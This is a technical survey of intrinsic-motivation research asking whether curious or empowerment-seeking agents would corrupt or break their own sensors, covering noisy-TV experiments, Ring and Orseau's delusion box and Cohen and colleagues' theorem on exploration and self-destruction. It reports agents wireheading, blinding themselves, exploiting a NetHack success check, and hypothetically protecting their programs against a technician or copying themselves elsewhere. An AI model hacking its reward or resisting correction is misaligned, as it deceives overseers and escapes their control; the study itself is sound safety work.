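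Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) show in *Keep Your Options Open* how maximising empowerment can prevent a loss of control. They simulated a pole hinged to a cart and calculated its empowerment, meaning how much ten pushes on the cart could influence the pole's final angle. Empowerment falls abruptly to zero beyond a critical tilt, because no sequence of pushes can then affect where the pole ends up. An agent that chose the push leading to the highest empowerment kept the pole upright, although nobody had given it that task. A robot whose camera is sliding off a table faces a comparable threshold. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* proposes empowerment as a general way to quantify a robot's self-preservation.

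The protection covers only effects that occur within the number of steps in the calculation. It covers a blow to the lens, which has an immediate effect, but may not cover slow wear. It also covers only the sensors that the designer includes in the calculation. *Empowerment* (2013) describes an agent in a grid world with a box, where the agent's empowerment at each position depends on whether its sensors register the box. By the same logic, a robot whose designer calculates empowerment from wheel positions alone has no reason to protect its camera.

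Sensor costs can also reverse the incentive. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes work on evolving sensors in which each sensor carried an additional cost. Certain sensors reliably disappeared, while others provided enough empowerment to justify their cost. In that work, evolution selected among designs, but a robot that has to power each of its sensors might likewise gain by losing one.

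A further exception arises because empowerment measures the agent's influence rather than its knowledge. In the alarm example it favours play, since the agent can change the digits on a running display. A camera that has come loose and swings with every movement of the arm could also raise empowerment, because the robot would have more control over the image even though its view of the room would be worse.

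Skill discovery shares most of this protection. If the discriminator receives only camera images, a broken camera makes all skills look the same and each earns nothing. However, if the simulator repairs the camera between episodes, the objective rewards the agent for having one skill that breaks it. When only one of ten skills always breaks the camera, the discriminator can recognise that skill perfectly from its black images, and the skill earns the maximum reward of about 2.3 per step once the image has gone black.

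### Experiments with noisy televisions

Researchers have often tested whether unpredictable images attract curious agents, usually with a television that shows noise. This attraction is a failure known as the noisy-TV problem. None of the experiments described here lets an agent permanently destroy its own camera.

In 2018, Burda and colleagues gave a theoretical reason why an agent rewarded for prediction errors should seek out whatever is most random. Even a perfect forward model makes errors when events are random, and the expected reward equals the entropy of the event. They had not observed this behaviour in the games among their 54 test environments, so they built a case where it could happen.

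Burda and colleagues started an agent in a simulated maze of nine rooms, as far as possible from a goal that gave a reward of 1. Agents with that reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also earned a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in long runs.

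An accident in the same study came closer to sensor damage. Two agents rewarded for curiosity played Pong against each other, and their rallies grew so long that they broke the game program. The background began to cycle randomly through colours and the game stopped responding to the agents' actions, which crashed their policy. The reward for curiosity led the agents to behaviour that corrupted what they saw, though there is no sign that they were seeking the colours.

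*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports an unintended trap for a curious agent in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves one maze and enters another. The agent repeatedly drove in and out while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the banks' locations nor the explosions. Its score rose because banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, so a designer who watched only the score would have thought exploration was going well, even though the agent covered much less of the maze.

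Later experiments gave the agent direct control of the noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next game image with an unrelated photograph. Agents using random network distillation got stuck on this action, as did agents using the method of Pathak and colleagues, which ignores details unrelated to the agent's actions. In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) let the agent carry the television through a maze and watch white noise whenever it chose, so it could not leave the distraction behind in another room. Random network distillation performed poorly here too.

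### Remedies for attraction to noise

Most remedies try to pay the agent only for the part of its surprise that learning could remove. Mavor-Parker and colleagues train the forward model to predict how noisy each outcome will be as well as what it will be, and subtract the noise:

r = (1/D) Σⱼ [ (sⱼ − ŝⱼ)² − ησ̂ⱼ² ]

Here D is the number of values in the observation, sⱼ is one of them, ŝⱼ is its prediction, σ̂ⱼ² is the predicted noise and η sets how much of it to subtract. In a small grid world where one action scrambled about half of the agent's view, this noise made ordinary curious agents visit far fewer places but barely affected agents with the corrected reward.

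Le and colleagues use a memory of past surprises instead. A network reconstructs each new prediction error, and the agent earns reward only if the reconstruction fails. White noise soon brings little reward, because the network learns to copy any random pattern. Adding the memory improved random network distillation by around 25% in the maze with the portable television. The combined method scored about 0.9, compared with 0.85 for an agent without any intrinsic reward, so most of the benefit came from undoing harm that curiosity had caused.

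*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) subtracts an estimate of the error that would remain after training. A second network, the critic, learns this estimate from the forward model's error just after each update. Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always shows the same picture of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the other half show a new random picture on every visit. The table gives the forward model's average error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps.

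| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation on the pictures | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Learning progress over one update | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that guessed mid-grey for every pixel would have an error of about 7.07, so the agents with the prediction-error reward learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. Random movement does well partly because the grid has no walls. The two versions of random network distillation differ only in their input, but the noise attracts the agent that computes novelty from pictures much more than the one that computes it from position. This difference supports the first premise of the argument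 about the camera.

Learning progress did worse than random movement in this test but did well in the work of Hou and colleagues, probably because the two groups measure it differently. Bhaskara and Wang compare errors on a single noisy sample before and after one update. Hou and colleagues use their second network to average the earlier error, and prove that without this averaging the reward can be negative even when the agent has gained information.

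Hou and colleagues tested their method, learning-progress monitoring, in three versions of a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. One version had no noise, one had a wall that showed random pixels, and in one the idle action replaced the whole camera image with an unrelated photograph. Their agent visited the most places in both noisy versions, 1,434 with the wall and 1,340 with the idle action. A rival method did best in the version without noise, with 1,276. Averaged over all three versions, their agent visited 7.6% more places than the runner-up.

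In another of their tests, a simulated car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. An additional control freezes the car and replaces all the agent's readings, which are the car's position and speed, with random numbers. The table shows the share of possible situations that each agent visited.

| Method | Without the noise control | With it | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
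| Disagreement among several forward models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error on action-related features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning-progress monitoring was the most robust, but two of these methods explored more than it did when there was no noise to avoid. With the noise control, its lead over the disagreement method is uncertain, because its standard deviation was almost 15 percentage points over five runs and the two methods' results overlap considerably.

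### How a broken camera differs from a television

A noisy television and a camera full of static affect the reward in the same way, because both supply readings that an agent cannot learn to predict. A reward that ignores unlearnable surprise gives the agent no lasting reason to seek out either. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the choice of reward matters.

They are weaker evidence that a remedy would protect the camera. A television is one object in the room, which an intact camera shows accurately, and the robot can turn away from it to see everything else. Once the camera breaks, static covers the whole image wherever the robot turns. The idle action of Hou and colleagues is closer to a broken camera because it replaces the entire image, but the agent sees normally again as soon as it does something else.

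The remedies also work only after the agent has experienced the noise. In a test with handwritten digits, the reward for random images fell to zero after about 150 training steps with Hou and colleagues' method and about 400 with Mavor-Parker and colleagues'. Bhaskara and Wang report that their critic took about 400 steps to come within 5% of the true noise level. That is quick enough for an agent that can then look elsewhere, but a robot that broke its only camera would learn that static is worthless only after it could no longer see anything else.

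To prevent the damage, the agent must expect little reward from breaking the camera before it first does so. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that their noise estimates may be unreliable for observations unlike the training data, and the first image from a broken camera is such an observation. The remedies should transfer better to simulators that restore the camera after each trial, because the agent can then learn from repeated breaks as it does from repeated visits to a television.

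One trained agent learned to distort its own perception in a way that earned it reward. *Motif* (2023) describes an agent that played NetHack with an extrinsic reward for finding a character called the oracle and an intrinsic reward derived from AI feedback. The agent learned to kill a yellow mold and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed near a monster without attacking it until the monster appeared to be the oracle and the game's software registered the task as complete. Agents trained with only the extrinsic reward did not learn to do this.

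This example is relevant to whether an agent could discover the benefit of a broken camera, because the agent found a route of several steps to a false observation. However, it could restart the game as often as it needed. The hallucination also wears off, and the agent was exploiting a flaw in how the software checked for success rather than seeking novelty.

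## Ideal agents that can alter their own inputs

A trained robot might damage its camera because it has not yet learned enough to avoid doing so. Theorists can set that explanation aside by studying ideal agents, which draw the best possible conclusions from their evidence and have unlimited time to compute. If an ideal agent still corrupts its own observations, greater intelligence would not have prevented it, and the cause is probably what the agent maximises.

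Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analyse ideal agents that can alter their own inputs. Their design follows AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner. The agent treats its environment as an unknown computer program that takes in actions and returns observations. It starts with a prior, ρ, which gives every candidate program a probability. After each observation, it discards the programs that would have produced a different one. The total prior probability of the programs consistent with the history h of actions and observations is ρ(h). To choose an action, the agent considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number the agent computes from its history, and a reward is one kind of utility. No real computer could do the full calculation.

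Ring and Orseau then place a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a program d, and it receives

o = d(oᵉ)

where oᵉ is the observation that the world sent. At first d passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can make it return anything, such as a picture of an empty room. The agent does not know about the box at the start. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become as confident of the box's existence as each of their arguments requires.

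### Four agents and the delusion box

The four agents differ only in their utility and in the future steps that count.

| Agent | Utility | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward contained in the observation, from 0 to 1 | The next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations meet a fixed goal, at most once | All steps, each with half the weight of the one before |
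| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each correctly predicted observation | The next m steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), which rises as the agent rules out programs | Only the step m steps ahead |

Statement 1 is that the reward-seeking agent will use the box. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. If it programs the box to show a reward of 1, it expects at least P per step. If it leaves the box alone, it expects at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), which assumes it would get the full reward in a world without a box. Using the box therefore has the higher expected reward once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). For example, an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box will use it once it is about 67% sure the box exists.

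Statement 2 is the same claim for the goal-seeking agent. Suppose its goal is for the camera to show a red block beside the door. Pushing the block there takes ten steps, but the box can display that picture after one. Each step of delay halves the utility, so the agent uses the box as soon as P exceeds 2¹⁻¹⁰, or about 0.2%. Any agent that invents its own goals and checks them against its camera images could take the same shortcut.

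The prediction-seeking agent, the subject of Statement 3, goes further and blinds itself. An ideal predictor makes roughly −log₂ ρ(q) errors before it settles on a program q with prior probability ρ(q). If the program for the true world had a prior of one in a million, that would be about 20 errors. However, many programs contain a delusion box, so together they have a higher prior than the one true program. If their total were one in 16, the agent would make only about four errors before concluding that it controls its own inputs. It can then write a program that shows the same image forever and predict every observation correctly, whereas observing the real world could only add errors.

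A reward-seeking agent can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of its observation unchanged, so it does not have to stop seeing its environment. The goal-seeking agent has to replace the images it receives, because its goal refers to them.

In Statement 4, the favourable one, the optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently use the box. The agent earns utility by ruling out programs. From images it has chosen itself, it can confirm at most that the world contains such a box, which is true under many programs. To narrow these down to the true one, it has to observe the world behind the box.

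Ring and Orseau call these results statements with arguments, and don't claim to have proved them all as theorems. Statement 4 is also narrower than the others, because it covers only an agent that already knows what each action will lead to and picks the actions that would rule out the most programs. They only expect that an agent that still has to learn this will behave similarly.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

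So far, the agents can delude themselves without risk because nothing can happen to them while they do. Ring and Orseau next store the agent's program inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it. They compare the four agents with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its program is unchanged and 0 otherwise.

An agent that seeks only to survive explores poorly. Suppose an environment deletes the agent for one step whenever it takes a certain action, then restores it. Once the survival agent considers this likely enough, it never takes that action again, even if the danger has long since passed (Statement 5).

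The reward-seeking agent comes to resemble the survival agent. Ring and Orseau show this in a simplified case, where the environment can only replace the agent with a "simpleton" program that always acts the same way and receives a reward of 0. With the box, the original agent receives a reward of 1 at every step while its program survives. Its utilities then equal the survival agent's, so the optimal versions of the two behave alike (Statement 6). The agent can still watch for threats because the box leaves the rest of the observation intact.

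If the prediction-seeking agent watches for threats, it receives observations that it may fail to predict. It has to trade safety against utility, and may well choose the delusion box. The goal-seeking agent faces a similar conflict. It might find a safe place and then delude itself there, or pursue its real goal if that is less dangerous. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to reach safety. A self-deluding agent could treat a technician who came to restore the true camera image as a threat, so self-delusion can also lead to side effects in the world.

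The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program, which it needs to choose informative actions, and so becomes more cautious. It does not turn into a survival agent, though, because an intact program brings it no utility by itself (Statement 7). Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. They recommend it because it does what its designers specified, which was to learn. But its utility gives it no reason to avoid breaking a vase when the breakage would be informative.

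### Static from a broken camera

The favourable result depends on the delusion box being unable to add entropy to the agent's observations. The box runs a program that the agent wrote, and a fixed function of an observation can never have more entropy than the observation itself. A loose camera cable has no such limit, because it can add true randomness.

This changes what the knowledge-seeking agent should do. No short program predicts true static, so each random bit roughly halves the remaining probability, ρ(h). Suppose, as in the earlier example with invented numbers, that static carries 8 unpredictable bits per step and the intact image carries 1. Ten steps of static then shrink ρ(h) by a factor of about 2⁸⁰, while ten steps of looking at the room shrink it by about 2¹⁰. By Ring and Orseau's own utility function, the agent should break the camera. This choice looks sensible in their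 framework because the framework contains only deterministic programs, so apparent static would have to come from some very long program that the agent was learning bit by bit, whereas real static doesn't come from such a program.

The box is also easy to switch off. The agent writes a new program at each step, so it can try the box once, learn how it works and return to normal observations. Statement 4 allows this because it rules out only consistent use. By contrast, a robot that cracks its only lens as an experiment cannot undo the damage.

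### Information gain in noisy worlds

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed the knowledge-seeking agent as a fully autonomous agent that needs no teacher to supply rewards. He proved that, for a class of horizon functions, it eventually explores optimally.

Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a master's thesis, explains why this does not extend to noisy worlds. Before each observation e, the agent's beliefs give it a probability

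ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

where the sum runs over the hypotheses ν, w(ν) is the agent's confidence in a hypothesis, and ν(e) is the probability that the hypothesis gives to e. An observation can be improbable because the agent does not know which hypothesis is true, or because the true hypothesis is itself random. In a deterministic world only ignorance makes an observation improbable, so an agent that seeks improbable observations also learns. Aslanides describes two such agents: Square, with utility −ξ(e), and Shannon, with utility −log ξ(e). Both seek entropy, and in a random world they can get it from noise without learning anything.

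A prior whose probabilities don't sum to one can mislead an entropy-seeking agent even when every observation is predictable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give an example with two possible worlds, either of which may end. One action shows the agent which world it is in, but yields an observation only 10% of the time. The other yields an observation half of the time, but it is the same in both worlds. The agent scores the useful action at 0.432 and the useless one at 0.5 because it counts the chance that the world ends as knowledge. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one fixes this, but noise still distracts the agent.

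Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced entropy with information gain. Their agent is called KL-KSA, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its utility is the fall in the entropy of its beliefs about which hypothesis is true. The expected value can be written as

expected information gain = H(ξ) − Σ w(ν) H(ν)

in which H(ξ) is the total unpredictability of the next observation and H(ν) is the part that would remain if the agent knew ν to be true. For static that every hypothesis treats as 8 bits of noise, this gives 8 − 8 = 0. If every hypothesis were deterministic, the second term would vanish and KL-KSA would value static as highly as the Shannon agent does. Its indifference to noise therefore requires hypotheses that allow for noise.

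Orseau and colleagues report that KL-KSA does not treat noise as information, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. A robot whose only camera is permanently broken is close to being in such a trap, so these findings are directly relevant to sensor damage. The results hold only if the true environment is in a countable set of hypotheses, which can be as broad as all computable random environments.

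Even then, the agent can avoid only the traps that its evidence or its prior gives it reason to expect. Its behavior also depends on its horizon. In the earlier camera example, an information-seeking robot broke the camera when it had only three steps. Nor can observation remove every doubt. Aslanides mentions the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue next Tuesday, which no observation made before Tuesday can rule out. The hypothesis that a camera will fail next Tuesday is just as hard to dismiss.

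Aslanides states that KL-KSA is guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in general environments, whereas Leike and Hutter state the guarantee for deterministic computable ones. Either guarantee is weak evidence that the agent is safe. Aslanides notes that once an agent has fallen into a trap that no policy can leave, every policy counts as optimal. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a theorem that links such guarantees to the agent's destruction.

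### Knowledge-seeking agents in a gridworld

Aslanides built working approximations of these agents in AIXIjs, a program that runs in a web browser. The agents move through a maze on a 10-by-10 grid and sense only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. They plan six steps ahead by simulating 600 possible futures before each move.

In the "Hooked on noise" demonstration, a tile next to the starting position emits random observations from a large set, much like the television in the noisy-TV experiments. The Square and Shannon agents stayed with the noise and did not explore, while KL-KSA ignored it and explored normally. Aslanides designed the maze to trap the entropy-seeking agents, so the result shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

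A second experiment used a maze with a dispenser that gave a reward at random, 75% of the time, and no tile built to distract the agents. The table shows the average share of the maze that each agent had visited after 200 steps, over 50 runs, with the standard deviation.

| Agent | Unsure only where the dispenser is | Unsure about every tile |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
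| Square | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

In the first column, an agent that finds the dispenser has nothing left to learn. The entropy-seeking agents then stay beside it, because its payouts are the only randomness left in the maze. KL-KSA then values all actions equally and wanders at random, so part of its lead there is luck. In the second column, KL-KSA still has a reason to visit new tiles, and its lead over the Square agent is clear. The Shannon agent's score is also low partly because its utility has no upper limit and the planner needs one, so Aslanides had to choose a limit arbitrarily.

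AIXIjs also includes something close to a delusion box. One tile lets a reward-seeking agent modify itself so that every later observation carries the maximum reward. The agent searched for the dispenser as usual until the tile came within its six-step horizon, then went straight to the tile and ignored everything else afterwards. A shorter horizon would have kept the agent away from the tile for longer, but a longer horizon protected the camera in the camera example, so designers can't rely on one choice of horizon to prevent both problems.

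### Utility defined on a model of the world

Knowledge-seeking agents escape self-delusion at the price of having no other aim. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, wanted a remedy for agents with ordinary goals. Hibbard's agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then computes utility from the state of the world according to that model. For a model q, the utility of a history h is

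u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

where the sum runs over the possible sequences z of hidden states. A robot that should put a red block beside the door would ask how probable it is that the block is there, given everything it has seen and done. If the robot has just pasted a picture of the block over its camera image, the model takes that action into account, and the picture adds nothing to the probability.

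In Hibbard's example, an agent can directly observe a true-or-false variable in its environment and earns utility for correctly predicting its next value. The variable takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. By watching it, the agent can predict with certainty on three steps out of four and guess on the other, for an average utility of 0.875. If the agent overwrites its observations, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it leaves them alone. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent would blind itself in the same world, because it earns utility for predicting its own input rather than the state of the world.

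In Hibbard's other example, the agent earns utility for matching a variable that it never observes directly and has to infer from two others. A random change about once every 100 steps makes old observations unreliable, so the agent always has a reason to keep observing. But Hibbard concedes that once an agent has learned an accurate model of a deterministic world, it places no extra value on further observations. A robot in a room where nothing moves by itself might therefore have no reason to protect its camera.

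Hibbard proves that the agent will not rewrite its utility function into one that rewards delusion, because it judges any rewrite by its current utility function. The proof assumes that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, that the discount factor is constant, and that the agent changes itself only if the change is a strict improvement.

The main objection is that the model may be wrong. A designer has to describe the goal, for instance as "the red block", before the agent has learned its model, and the description may match nothing in the model or several things. Coincidences can also mislead the agent, as when random events happen to follow one of its actions and it infers that the action caused them. A robot that mistakes a scratched lens for fog would underestimate the damage to its sensor. Hibbard expects the approach to work in the physical world, where designers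 know a good deal about what the agent will find, but he supports it with two small examples and no general proof.

Timing is a further difficulty for an agent that trains without a task. Hibbard's agent needs an accurate model before its utility function works, so it first spends a period pursuing a separate training utility to learn one. Reward-free training consists entirely of such a period. If the training utility rewards prediction error, the robot may break its camera before it switches to the safer utility function.

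### From ideal agents to trained ones

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, stress that these agents are meant as models of rational behaviour, not as practical algorithms. Listing every possible 6-by-6 grid with two kinds of tile would take about 70 billion hypotheses, more than their computer's memory could hold. They had to tell the agents in advance which features of the maze were uncertain, and that choice strongly affected the agents' behaviour. Leike and Hutter prove that a program can approximate near-optimal knowledge-seeking for a finite horizon. The program's answer approaches the right one the longer it runs, but there is no general way to tell when it is close enough.

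The unfavourable results seem to carry over to trained agents better than the favourable ones do. Statements 1 to 3 describe agents that reason perfectly and still corrupt their inputs, so a designer can't count on greater capability to prevent this. But the statements do not predict that a particular trained robot will corrupt its inputs. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already discovered the box, whereas a trained robot may never find out what would happen if it broke its camera.

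KL-KSA ignores noise only if its beliefs are nearly exact, and a trained network's beliefs are not. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) treats KL-KSA's information gain as one of several intrinsic motivations that an agent could compute with approximate inference. How well such an agent ignores noise depends on the approximation. If its approximate beliefs cannot represent static as noise, the agent will keep mistaking static for something it has yet to learn.

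## Why thorough exploration leads into danger

Exploration can harm an agent in two ways. The agent may seek out danger because dangerous situations are unfamiliar and earn a reward for novelty. Or it may come to harm without seeking danger, because it tries everything and eventually tries something that destroys it. The evidence for the first comes from video games and small simulated worlds. The second claim rests on a theorem that Cohen and colleagues proved for agents that seek an extrinsic reward.

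### Danger as a source of novelty

Burda and colleagues reported the best-known example in their 2018 paper on random network distillation. Their agent played Montezuma's Revenge and was rewarded for both points and novelty. Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another Atari game.

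*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* tentatively suggests that dangerous situations are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience, and that the method gives a larger reward for rare situations. The paper's record of one episode fits this explanation. The novelty reward spiked repeatedly as the agent passed through 17 rooms. Four of the spikes coincided with losing a life and eight with narrowly escaping an enemy.

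The evidence for this is still anecdotal. Burda and colleagues describe the behaviour in one paragraph, without counting how often it occurred or comparing it with what an agent without the novelty reward does when it runs out of points to collect. If the agent dances with the skull because doing so is rare, the dance should fade as it becomes familiar, but they don't report whether it did. The game score may also have influenced the behaviour in Montezuma's Revenge, though this is less likely in Pitfall!, where the agent never found any positive points. The agent jumps over the skull, so seeking such near misses causes damage only when it misjudges one.

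In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) counted deaths in a more controlled setting. Their grid world contains lava, which ends the episode, and ice, on which the agent slips at random. The agent starts in a corner and must pass through a gap between walls and lava to reach the rest of the grid. Over 10,000 steps without extrinsic reward, an agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most places but often died. It kept trying to predict its movements on the ice and slipped into the lava. An agent rewarded for empowerment stayed where it started and never died. An agent that received the sum of the two rewards explored most of the grid and had a better ratio of discoveries to deaths.

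On this account, the agent died because the unpredictable ice lay next to the lava, not because the lava attracted it. Exact information gain would have stopped rewarding the agent for exploring the ice once it had learned the odds of slipping, but the estimate that Mantiuk and colleagues used still counted randomness that experience could not remove. They also tested an agent that learned its own model of the grid from images, and combining the two rewards helped that agent less.

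### Why curious game players avoid dying

Other curious agents learned to stay alive. Burda and colleagues trained agents to play games with prediction error as their only reward, and the agents avoided dying because it sent them back to the start of the game, which was already familiar.

In the game Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and each hit removes a brick. The longer the agent keeps the ball in play, the more complicated the pattern of remaining bricks becomes, and the harder it is to predict. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. An agent that seeks prediction errors therefore keeps the ball in play and scores points, even though the score is not part of its reward.

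This caution has limits, because a player who restarts loses only the time it takes to replay the opening. In the paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues imagine a player, Alice, who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If her rewards stopped counting at the end of a game, she would lose all future rewards by failing, and she might never try.

As an invented example, suppose the manoeuvre succeeds one time in ten and opens a room worth 100 units of novelty. Failure ends the game, and Alice loses 5 units by having to replay the opening. The attempt then gains her 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 units on average. If failure instead ended all rewards, and Alice could otherwise expect another 20 units from the rooms she already knows, the attempt would lose her 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 units on average.

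### Machines that nobody resets

By this reasoning, a robot that can be destroyed only once would be more careful than a game-playing agent if it could predict that destruction ends its rewards. But the game-playing agents learned caution by dying many times and returning to a familiar start. A robot that falls down a stairwell may send back no data, so if it expected the fall to be novel, nothing corrects its estimate of what the fall is worth.

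A designer can supply the missing caution by programming in the consequences of death, but the agent's behaviour then depends on how the designer represents death. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, discusses agents that earn reward for variety in their own actions and in the states that follow. In theory, they will avoid death because it allows little or no variety of action. Kiefer argues that their seemingly goal-directed behaviour depends on a "survival instinct" implicit in the way the designer divides the system into actions and states. A different division might remove that instinct. For example, the parts of a shattered robot can lie in a great many arrangements, so a designer who counted those arrangements as variety might end up rewarding the robot for shattering.

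Games that restart come close to satisfying an assumption called ergodicity. In an ergodic environment, an agent that acts suitably can get from any state to any other with probability 1, so it can recover from every mistake. A room of wooden blocks is roughly ergodic for a robot that can restack them. If the robot can also break its only camera, the room is no longer ergodic unless a technician replaces the camera.

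Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that environments are ergodic, which rules out catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues object that this differs from the usual simplifying assumption. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse with real noise, but one designed for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in a real environment. They compare the problem to raising a child, whose parents try to keep its surroundings nearly ergodic, so that it may break an arm but not its neck, until it knows enough to recognise which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

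### A guarantee that requires trying everything

The theorem concerns agents that have to learn without assuming ergodicity. At step t, after a history h, the value of a policy π is

V^π(h) = (1/Γₜ) E[ γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + … | h ]

where each reward r lies between 0 and 1, the γs are the discount weights, and Γₜ is the sum of the weights from step t onwards. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1. V*(h) is the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same history.

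An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a program can compute,

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

with probability 1 as time goes on. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero. Take two levers, one of which pays out two times in three and the other one time in three. A strongly optimal agent's probability of choosing the better lever has to approach 1. A weakly optimal agent only has to choose it on a share of steps that approaches 100%, so it may keep making occasional excursions to the worse lever.

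Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best that is possible from its current situation, so a robot that has lost an arm only has to do as well as a one-armed robot can. For a long time, nobody knew whether any agent could meet the strong version of this standard in all computable environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter constructed one, called Inq, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). It works as long as it does not become more and more farsighted over time. The more information Inq expects to gain from exploring, the more likely it is to explore.

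Their later theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven. Under this assumption, the agent's value never approaches 1, which means the agent cannot find near-maximal rewards that last forever. Maximal rewards may still occur infinitely often, as long as they do not fill most of the agent's horizon. Without the assumption, an agent that found permanent near-maximal rewards could stop exploring, because it would have almost nothing left to gain.

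Cohen and colleagues then prove that for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. For example, breaking its lens stays accessible to a robot that keeps returning to some recognisable situation, such as the top of a ramp, from which a fixed routine of, say, ten moves has at least a 1% chance of breaking the lens. The event becomes inaccessible if such opportunities eventually stop. The theorem for weakly optimal agents is similar, except that an event counts as accessible only if the situation recurs on a positive share of all steps.

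### The proof

The main step is the "try everything" lemma, which applies to any situation that recurs forever, any routine that a program can specify, and any number of steps m. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will infinitely often start the routine in that situation and follow it for m steps.

Cohen and colleagues prove this by contradiction. The proof is easiest to follow for a single move. Suppose the robot has rolled off the ramp three times and never does so again. Suppose also that a second world behaves exactly like the real one until the robot rolls off a fourth time, after which it always receives the maximum reward. A program can compute this second world, so the guarantee must hold there too. Since the robot never rolls off a fourth time, it would have the same experiences in both worlds.

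In the second world, the robot could achieve a value of 1 each time it returns to the top of the ramp. Under the No Heaven assumption, its actual value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap never closes, so the robot is not asymptotically optimal in the second world after all. The same argument works for any number of earlier attempts, so the robot has to keep rolling off the ramp. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to longer routines one step at a time.

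The theorem follows quickly. Each separate attempt has at least some fixed chance ε of causing the event, so the probability that the event has still not happened after n attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each attempt carries an independent 1% risk of harm, the agent's probability of avoiding harm is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Because the agent never stops making attempts, this probability approaches zero.

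The agent keeps repeating the dangerous routine because it can never rule out that one more attempt would bring permanent bliss. The proof does not assume that the agent seeks damage, or even that it considers damage likely to benefit it. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them had a similar worry as a child, that he might be able to fly if he jumped from high enough up. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it troubled him that he could not settle the matter and might be missing a great deal.

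### What "incapacitated" means

The paper's title comes from applying the theorem to the agent's destruction. Either the agent is destroyed, or it reaches a point after which it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second case incapacitated. They concede that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot normally has the means, and could lose them only by losing many other abilities too, like a robot stuck in a padded corner with a dead motor.

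The paper deliberately leaves "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. Neither definition is quite right, since an agent might first arrange for a copy of itself to run on another machine. The theorem covers every event, so it holds under any definition and also applies to side effects that leave the agent unharmed. If a robot with this guarantee shares a house with an heirloom vase, it will eventually break the vase unless it loses the opportunity, for instance because someone locks the vase away.

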